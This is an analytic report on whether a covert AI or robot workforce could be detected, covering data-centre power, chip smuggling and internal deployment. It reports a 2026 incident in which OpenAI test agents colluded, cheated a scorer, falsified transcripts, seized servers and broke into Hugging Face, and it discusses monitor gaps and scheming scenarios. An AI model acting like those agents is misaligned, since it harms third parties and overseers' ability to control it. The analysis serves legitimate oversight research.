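Every agent in a hidden AI workforce would need a share of a chip, and the chips would need electricity, cooling and a building. Anyone who wanted millions of agents would therefore have to obtain a lot of conspicuous equipment. Investigators often caught North Korea's remote workers through equipment too, in their case the laptops that employers had sent them.

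### What the agents need

One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as the average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the rest of the server and, using Nvidia's specifications, puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Cooling takes additional electricity.

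Manufacturers, resellers and customs offices keep records of the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that records from suppliers of a data centre's many other specialised parts could also point to an undeclared site. Power usually arrives through transmission lines and substations. Public satellite images already show the lines that serve aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers it unlikely that any large data centre today relies on buried lines. A data centre's waste heat also shows up in infrared images.

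An operator could generate its own power secretly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that this may be possible on a substantial scale, since some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts. The site would still have to release its heat. Putting it all underground would hide the building but not the digging, although watchers who notice the digging may not be able to tell what it is for, as happened for some years with Fordow.

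### How Epoch AI measures a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres is the best public evidence on how much outsiders can see. *Methodology* explains how Epoch AI's researchers build it.

Researchers looking for data centres first have to learn that a site exists, usually from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another database. A rough location can be enough. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in an Ohio business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

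Next they look for permits. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the main supply fails, and because these pollute the air, American operators normally need an air quality permit. Many local governments publish the permits online, with the number and capacity of the generators. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity gives a rough idea of its size. The estimate is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centres, some of which have much less backup than they need to run at full power.

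Satellite images then show how far construction has got. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are coarse, but frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To see more detail, Epoch AI buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation nearby.

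The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, measure the fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas turn this into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. It then infers the type of chip from what the owner has been buying, and estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the server need.

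For a Google building in Omaha, the model's estimate of cooling capacity is close to the figure derived from a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Other estimates are less exact. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure. In practice the model's estimates have been closer than that. They were almost perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI could check the cooling capacity directly, and between 77% and 118% of the reference value where it had some other estimate to compare. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit those reference values, which makes the test easier to pass. It more cautiously puts estimates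 of IT power within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 300 megawatts would probably have between about 215 and 420.

Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

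These errors would matter little to someone who wants to know whether a secret site exists. For that purpose, the method is weakest at its first step, finding the site, because an owner who is hiding a data centre doesn't announce it or file a public permit. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings after a newspaper had narrowed the search to one county. Intelligence services have better images and their own informants, but they would still need a reason to look in the right place.

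### How much computing is on the map

When Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 large American data centres. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), they held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received by then, a share it rounds to 15%. The database was missing the other 85% or so of the world's AI computing. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that coverage had grown to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

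Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly American ones and mostly those that opened in 2024 or later, so many of the chips in the remaining 54% are probably in older, smaller or foreign data centres whose owners haven't tried to conceal them. It acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips exist from sales and compares that total with the chips it has located. The share it hasn't located could be anywhere from 21% to 70%, a range too wide for a covert project with 1% of the world's chips to make a visible difference. Outsiders who want to find a project of that size have to look for the site itself or follow the chips.

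### Chips that go missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Their record is the best available evidence on whether large numbers of chips can move without the American government knowing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

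The estimate combines two calculations of how many chips were smuggled into China, one based on chips diverted from legitimate buyers or sellers and the other on chips resold inside China. For the first, Epoch AI added up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

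The estimate depends most on the adjustment for undiscovered smuggling, which has little evidence behind it. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators have found about 25% of the diverted chips. It bases this partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect 33%. At a 25% detection rate, each chip in a confirmed case represents four diverted chips. It would represent ten at 10%, and 1.25 at 80%, which is the top of the range, although a footnote gives the top as 60%. The diversion calculation produces a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

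The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of sellers. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them pulls the median up.

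Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) covered only 2024, and an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk extended its figures to 2025. The table gives each median in H100-equivalents, with the 90% interval in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
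| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total through 2025 | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Much of the gap comes from assumptions about the type of chip. For 2024, CNAS's model gives about 136,000 chips and Epoch AI's about 169,000, but Epoch AI assumes that more of them were recent, powerful ones. The three estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent. Epoch AI based much of its resale calculation on CNAS's, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure, so a mistake by CNAS could have spread to all three.

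Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has shown in court where the other 50,000 or so are, or that they went to China.

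Trade records can reveal smaller shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. American rules already require exporters to find out who will end up with the chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports gaps in enforcement, especially where the chips pass through intermediaries.

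If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, buyers in China obtained more than half a million H100-equivalents that American law was supposed to keep from them. This is strong evidence that large purchases can go undetected for a while, but much weaker evidence that one actor could gather those chips and use them in secret, because many sellers handled a few dozen chips at a time for many different customers. Selling restricted chips also isn't illegal inside China, so the buyers had little reason to hide them once they had arrived.

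### What a state could divert before an agreement

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing in the year before an agreement (80% interval). The estimate assumes that China diverts the chips competently and that the United States carries out the group's recommended policies just as competently. It covers only what China would hold when the agreement begins, and inspectors might still find the secret project later.

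In the group's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project with about 500,000. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain very uncertain, and that more research could improve the estimate considerably.

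Smugglers seem to have already exceeded the top of that range. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they smuggled 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world total, while the AI Futures Project's upper figure is 1.4%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the smuggling went on for more than a year, supplied many separate buyers and left enough evidence for indictments. But the gap does show how much the AI Futures Project's estimate depends on assuming that American policy would work better than it has so far.

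Friedman makes a broader version of this criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy needs. By the scenario's own figures, anything like it has only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and the agreement has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. An estimate that holds only under competent enforcement is of little use for the years when enforcement is poor.

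Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, considers an agreement that would restrict a huge stock of chips but leave them in working order. If the agreement broke down, a government could turn these chips, the "dry tinder", back to unrestricted AI research. Each side would deter the other from violating the agreement by threatening to destroy its data centres. Davidson's first doubt about this threat is whether either side would detect violations quickly and reliably enough to carry it out.

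The AI Futures Project mainly argues that a covert project would be too small to matter quickly. It would have 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25%, and its AI research would fall far behind that of the open projects. This is a good reason to expect a covert project to lose a race, but it is much less reassuring about a hidden labour force. An actor who wants workers for a coup or a weapons programme needs enough of them to do the job, however many agents everyone else has.

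### Half a million chips as a workforce

The world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed about 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, or about 0.66 kilowatts each. At that rate, a project with 500,000 would need 330 megawatts. With slightly more efficient chips, at 0.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, it would need 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's forecast for xAI's Colossus 2 site, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents and about a gigawatt of power, implies a similar 0.7 kilowatts each.

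Older chips would need more power. Half a million actual H100s would draw 650 megawatts at the server specifications above, before cooling. Better chips should bring the figure below 300 megawatts by 2029, but nobody knows which chips a covert project could get.

The number of agents is far less certain than the power. On Karnofsky's estimate that each worker needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, one H100-equivalent can run eight agents, so

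500,000 × 8 = 4 million agents.

If each worked at human speed around the clock, they would put in as many hours as about 19 million American employees. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the AI Futures Project's range and for the lowest and highest estimates of the human brain's computing power.

| Computing needed per agent | 200,000 H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
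| 10¹³ operations a second | 16 million agents | 40 million | 224 million |
| 10¹⁴ operations a second | 1.6 million agents | 4 million | 22 million |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second | 1,600 agents | 4,000 | 22,400 |
| Power at 0.66 kW per unit | 130 megawatts | 330 | 1,850 |

Estimates of the AI workforce that 500,000 chips could run therefore range from smaller than the combined staffs of Los Alamos and Bletchley Park to nearly as large as the population of Canada. Even an outsider who found the site and measured its power use perfectly would have only a vague idea of how much work it could do.

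The site would be easy to see if it were built like other data centres. It would need about ten cooling towers of the size used in Omaha. It would draw a little more power than two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Epoch AI puts each building at 147 megawatts. It would cost about $10 billion, mostly for chips and servers, based on Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

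Rival states would also have time to notice a new site being built. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt. A site a third as large could be ready sooner, though probably not within a few weeks. Rival states would therefore have a good chance of finding a single large site built for the purpose. But if the actor took over a known data centre instead, there would be no construction for them to detect.

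### Many small sites

Spreading the chips out would make each site less conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Both ranges are probably undercounts, particularly for China. Splitting 500,000 H100-equivalents into 50 sites of 10,000, each drawing up to 10 megawatts, would add between 4% and 15% to the number of data centres in the above-10-megawatt group. An intelligence service could plausibly examine every data centre in a group that size.

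With 100 H100-equivalents at each site, the actor would need 5,000 sites. For sites of that size, Koopmanschap and Barten find no power signature that outsiders could use to recognise AI use, because large hospitals, hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges draw similar loads. Electricity records can still help identify a building that uses too much power for its supposed purpose, but outsiders would need the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile government can block.

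More sites also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose watchers would find one large site at a rate of once a year. Splitting it into 5,000 small sites would delay the first discovery, on average, only if they would find each small site at a rate below once in 5,000 years. If the rate for each were once in 1,000 years, they would find the first one after about ten weeks on average.

That discovery would reveal only 100 chips, or 0.02% of the workforce, and would look like petty smuggling unless investigators could connect it to the rest. They might be able to, because somebody has to buy the equipment, pay for the electricity and replace parts that fail. If each site needed two technicians, the actor would have 10,000 extra people who could talk. On Grimes's formula, the chance of a leak from a group that size within five years is 18% at his lowest leak rate and 99% at his highest. Most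 of the technicians might not know what the chips were for, so a leak would be less likely to reveal the purpose.

How well chips work when spread across separate sites depends on the task. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly over very fast links. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that needs far less communication between sites and gave roughly the same results as ordinary training. The researchers tested it on models with between 35 million and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), which are small by current standards. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

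Running agents is easier to spread across sites than training a model. Each site can run its own copies if it has enough memory for one, and the copies need to exchange little more than messages and files. The slow progress of decentralised training is therefore reassuring about secret attempts to build a new leading model, but much less reassuring about a secret workforce that runs a model someone has already trained or stolen.

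### Phones and home computers

Ordinary phones and computers are a much less promising source of labour. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that training one leading model would require linking together about 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The post says it is just about imaginable that the Chinese government could enlist that many, but not secretly. It adds that slow connections and limited memory make small chips much less useful than their raw computing power suggests. Running agents would face the same problems, because a large model doesn't fit on a phone, and if it is split across many phones, each step has to wait for data to pass between them.

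This could change if people owned many more devices. At current rates of growth, the computing capacity of the world's consumer hardware would double by the mid-2030s, and an AI-driven boom could make that happen sooner. The AI Futures Project suggests governments might then have to limit production or redesign consumer chips so they can't train AI.

Better algorithms could make a small amount of hardware dangerous much sooner. After the AI Futures Project released its scenario, one critic argued that researchers will probably find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that controls on giant data centres would then fail to prevent a catastrophe. He wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. The reply was that both governments would then know the efficient method, and each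 could secretly run many copies of the resulting AI. If a breakthrough cut the computing each agent needs by a factor of 100, the four million agents in the example would need 5,000 H100-equivalents and about 3 megawatts, too little to identify from satellite images or electricity records.

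## Whether an AI workforce can be hidden inside a known company

A known AI company doesn't have to hide its chips or its power supply. Foreign satellites can photograph its data centres, but the company has an ordinary explanation for all the power they use. To detect a hidden workforce, outsiders would have to find out what the AI agents running there are doing, and for whom.

### What outsiders can learn

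Cooling equipment and generators indicate how much computing a site can hold, but a chip gives off much the same heat whether the agents running on it answer customers' questions or design weapons. Checking the site's power draw for signs of AI training also helps little, because serving customers and running a secret workforce both use an already trained model.

Suppose a company with a million H100-equivalents moves 1% of them from customers to a secret project. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each worker needs, those 10,000 units could run 80,000 agents. The site's power use need not change. Even if it rose by 1%, Epoch AI would be unlikely to notice, because its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only 80% of the time.

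Testing the models a company sells can't show whether it is hiding an AI workforce. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. A company's best models may also not be on sale. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more models to themselves, partly because rivals can't use a model that isn't sold. They found so little public evidence about internal use that they call parts of their analysis speculative.

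### The Apollo Research threat analysis

A company might give access to an internal model to all its staff, to chosen teams, or to only a few leaders. Stix and colleagues add that AI systems could eventually be the model's only users. Limiting access makes misuse by a rogue employee less likely, but it leaves fewer people who could object to how others use the model. Internal models may also have weaker safeguards, since companies have less incentive to protect their own staff from a badly behaved model than to protect customers. Some of these models may have permission to change the company's code, or even the systems that monitor them.

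One of the report's two scenarios concerns a scheming AI system, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company tells the system to improve AI research, and it soon cuts the cost of training to a third. Impressed managers give it more chips and more freedom. Ethics reviews, lawyers and attempts to change its instructions then slow the work. Each time the system gets round an obstacle and produces better results, training reinforces this behaviour. Eventually it uses the company's own chips to run research projects that nobody ordered, and it could go on to take control of the company.

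In the other scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the company's next model. Ordinary corporate abuses need many employees and leave a paper trail, but this group can give the work to agents. If the agents also improve the model through software alone, the company needs no new hardware, so there are no construction projects or chip purchases for outsiders to notice.

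Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with a short calculation. They assume that algorithms now improve threefold a year, so that after a year a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the computing. If AI researchers raise that to ninefold, the time t needed for a year's worth of ordinary progress satisfies

9ᵗ = 3, so t = ½ year.

They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the rate. Tripling it would multiply efficiency by 3³ = 27 a year, so a year's progress would take four months. At the detection rate of 0.2 a year used earlier, watchers would have about a 10% chance of discovering the project within six months.

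The report goes too far in concluding that such an explosion could be "virtually impossible to detect from the outside". That may well be true for anyone relying on satellites and sales records, but a spy or a disgruntled researcher could still reveal it. The scheming scenario also requires the company to overlook its own agents' activities for a long time. When the report appeared in 2025, there was hardly any evidence about whether a company would do that.

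### How many agents the companies already run

A hidden AI workforce is easier to overlook in a company that openly runs a large one. Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, and that before June its agents ran for less total time than its people worked. Pistillo and colleagues give a ratio of 5.7, which is presumably a later figure.

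An agent-workday is eight hours, so 3.1 of them come to 24.8 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for every researcher at work that day. The figure measures running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents has a similar weakness. If they spend 80% of their time waiting for a person, as its Claude sessions do, only about 6,000 are working at a given moment.

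Both companies measured themselves in units they chose, so nobody can use the figures to tell which has the larger workforce. Both also have a commercial interest in showing how much their products can do. OpenAI has called for rules requiring companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An outsider looking for undeclared agents currently has no verified total to compare them with.

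The people who work alongside the agents are the most likely witnesses to a hidden AI workforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. But a reviewer who reads only the finished code may learn little about what else the agents did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked together for several days without their developers' permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another.

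*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The three found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

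The agents divided up the work much as a human organisation would. While it was active, one agent handed out roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents and traced work given to nine of them back to this one. Other agents recruited those that had little time left, persuading them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

Human conspirators sometimes have second thoughts and tell someone. Many of these agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the board at the time quickly joined in. A company would be unwise to count on its agents to report one another.

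One of the two models in the incident was an internal research model that few OpenAI staff used and the company never intended to release. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It says in its technical report that adding the instructions and software from its public products could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into systems during the test. This supports Stix and colleagues' worry about weaker safeguards on internal models, although OpenAI measured the effect itself, after the incident.

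### How long it took OpenAI to notice

The attack followed two months of smaller incidents. The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Unsanctioned activity | When it happened | Who or what noticed | When OpenAI learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave each other messages and reach the internet during training | 12–26 May | An OpenAI team | Around 26 May | August |
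| Agents take control of an internal server | 26 June–4 July | A monitoring tool, then staff investigating an outage | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | By 26 August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, that week | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Agents take over more of OpenAI's systems | 19 July | A monitoring tool | 19 July | August |

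OpenAI saw several early signs of the problem but didn't understand them. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the hacking test and found that agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity made the server unavailable. When staff discovered that agents had taken over the server, they rebuilt it. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or realise how much the communication between agents mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

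Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its security software, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts, flagged the intrusion. Its staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff switched to a freely available model and reconstructed the attack within hours, but could not tell which model had carried it out.

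It took evidence from both companies to establish who was responsible for the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff investigating the previous day's alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that two of these matched credentials it had already replaced, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation.

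OpenAI therefore took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in that began on 11 July, or 69 days counting from the first message on 12 May. If unsanctioned work inside a company took an average of 69 days to detect, the constant-rate formula would give it an 83% chance of coming to light within four months, but only a 10% chance within a week. With an average of nine days, the chance within a week would be 54%. One case at one company can't establish an average, but these figures suggest that internal monitoring as OpenAI practised it in mid-2026 would catch a long project much more reliably than a short one.

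They may also be too optimistic, because they come from an incident that somebody discovered. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. The public doesn't know how many other incidents companies have kept to themselves or failed to notice.

### Why a deliberate secret would be harder to find

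The agents left a great deal of evidence. OpenAI gave the outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which let them reconstruct much of the attack hour by hour. The investigators found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI says none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements may concern different records. The falsified transcripts did not mislead for long, because the agents discussed the falsification openly in their recorded reasoning.

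In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not human readers, so the incident is weak evidence about a workforce that sets out to deceive people. The investigation also had limits. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. The investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI could redact their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

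The agents also drew attention by causing damage. They made a server unavailable, broke into another company and then triggered alarms by taking over more of OpenAI's systems. Agents doing secret research for an executive would not need to do any of this. Their work would have no victim to report it, and their use of the company's systems would look like that of thousands of other agents.

Finding quiet agents depends on somebody reading the records. Suppose 1,200 agents at Anthropic had each produced one flagged transcript in the same week. Staff read around 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week. If they chose at random, they would have about a 45% chance of reading at least one from the group. They presumably start with the most alarming transcripts, which would improve the odds of catching a break-in, but probably not of catching unauthorised research that looked like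 ordinary work. A single transcript could be enough to find the whole group if it mentioned a message board that led to all the others.

OpenAI's automated monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused more on internal coding than on research, and the company has since expanded it. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning exactly what to look for. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the work. On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours after the first alert to begin stopping the tests, and the agents gained deeper access in the meantime.

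### Hidden from the public, the staff or the leaders

A workforce hidden only from the public is the easiest to arrange, because companies' internal work is private unless they choose to describe it. The company has complete computing bills and logs, but outsiders can't see them. The main risk is that an employee talks. If 5,000 employees knew about the workforce, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 2% at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 71% at his highest. A spy could also learn the secret by recruiting one of those employees.

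If only 50 people knew, the yearly chance of a leak would be between 0.02% and 1.2% at the same rates. But those 50 would have to hide the project from the colleagues who allocate chips, pay bills and maintain the computers. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay, so 50 such people would use more than $350,000 worth. Somebody in the company would have a record of this, though each person's use would look normal beside that of the heaviest users elsewhere. Colleagues could learn from the logs what the computing was for, unless the company's leaders had restricted who could read them.

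If a company's leaders are hiding the workforce, they decide which employees see the bills and logs, and may be able to have records deleted. An engineer might still find the project, but would need surviving evidence and someone outside the leaders' control to report it to. Bills and logs become much more useful for detecting the project if the law or an agreement gives outside evaluators access that the leaders can't withdraw.

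A few employees, an outsider with stolen access, or the agents alone could hide a workforce from the company's leaders. The leaders can order a search of every log and question anyone they like, as OpenAI's leaders did once they understood what had happened, but they first need a reason to look and monitoring that the agents can't alter. Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming system might tamper with that monitoring, especially if AI agents also maintain it.

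Comparing computing bills with the work staff had ordered would expose agents nobody had authorised, but it would not have exposed the 1,200 agents at OpenAI, because they were all running as part of a test the company had approved.

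## Whether a force of robots could be built unseen

Robots have to be built one by one, unlike AI agents, which a company can simply copy, so an actor who wanted a million robot workers would need factories, suppliers and repair shops. Observers would therefore have more to look for, though how much a secret build-up stood out would depend on how many robots everyone else was building.

### How many robots there are

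The world's factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China, almost 38,500 in the United States, about 36,200 in Japan, 30,000 in South Korea and just under 25,000 in Germany. Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that stay beside one production line, so they would be of little use in a hidden labour force elsewhere. Humanoid robots could in principle do many jobs in places built for people.

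Humanoids are far rarer. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Three Chinese companies (AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH) shipped about three quarters of those. The American makers Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla had a combined 4% of the 2025 market, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

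A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted only 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to GDN Online (2026). TechNode (2026) puts the Chinese share of that total above 97%. The two firms' counts differ by almost 3,000 robots, even though the robots were sold openly and their makers had good reason to advertise sales.

Shipment counts can also miss robots that a company keeps for itself. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Tesla was building several hundred of its Optimus humanoids a week in August, mostly for its own testing and training. Even 300 a week would be 1,200 in four weeks, more than the 850 or so that put Booster Robotics in Counterpoint's top five for the whole quarter. Tesla was not on that list, presumably because it had delivered almost nothing to customers.

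### What today's humanoids can do

Some humanoids already do useful work. ITHome describes AgiBot robots that load machines and do assembly work in electronics and car-parts factories, and Galbot robots that serve in pharmacies every day. But most factory and warehouse projects are still trials. By Counterpoint Research's count, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses. TechNode reports that over 70% went to "industrial and commercial applications", a category broad enough to include robots that companies rent out for shows.

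Tesla programs the robots in its own factories for specific tasks and keeps them in supervised areas. On an earnings call in mid-2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that no humanoid can do generalised tasks and that impressive demonstrations are pre-programmed or remotely controlled, according to AllMind's transcript. Musk has a commercial interest in belittling his rivals, but at the time his remark also covered Tesla's own Optimus. A humanoid's hands are the hardest part to make durable. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, notes that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems.

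A large force of robots that need supervision would also need many people. If one person could supervise ten robots, a million robots would need 100,000 supervisors, close to the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. A secret robot force therefore makes much more sense once robots can work unsupervised.

### What a large force would need

Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). Its actuators, the motors and gears that move each joint, are among the most important. Musk told investors that no supply chain for such parts existed, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that in September 2026 Tesla approved three companies (Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua) to mass-produce components. An order for hundreds of thousands of sets of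 joints would be hard to miss in the accounts of suppliers like these.

Batteries and cameras are much less revealing, because carmakers and phone makers buy enormous numbers of them. A humanoid needs a far smaller battery than a car, so batteries for a robot force would add little to the car industry's orders, even though ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that battery supply limits how many cars Tesla can build.

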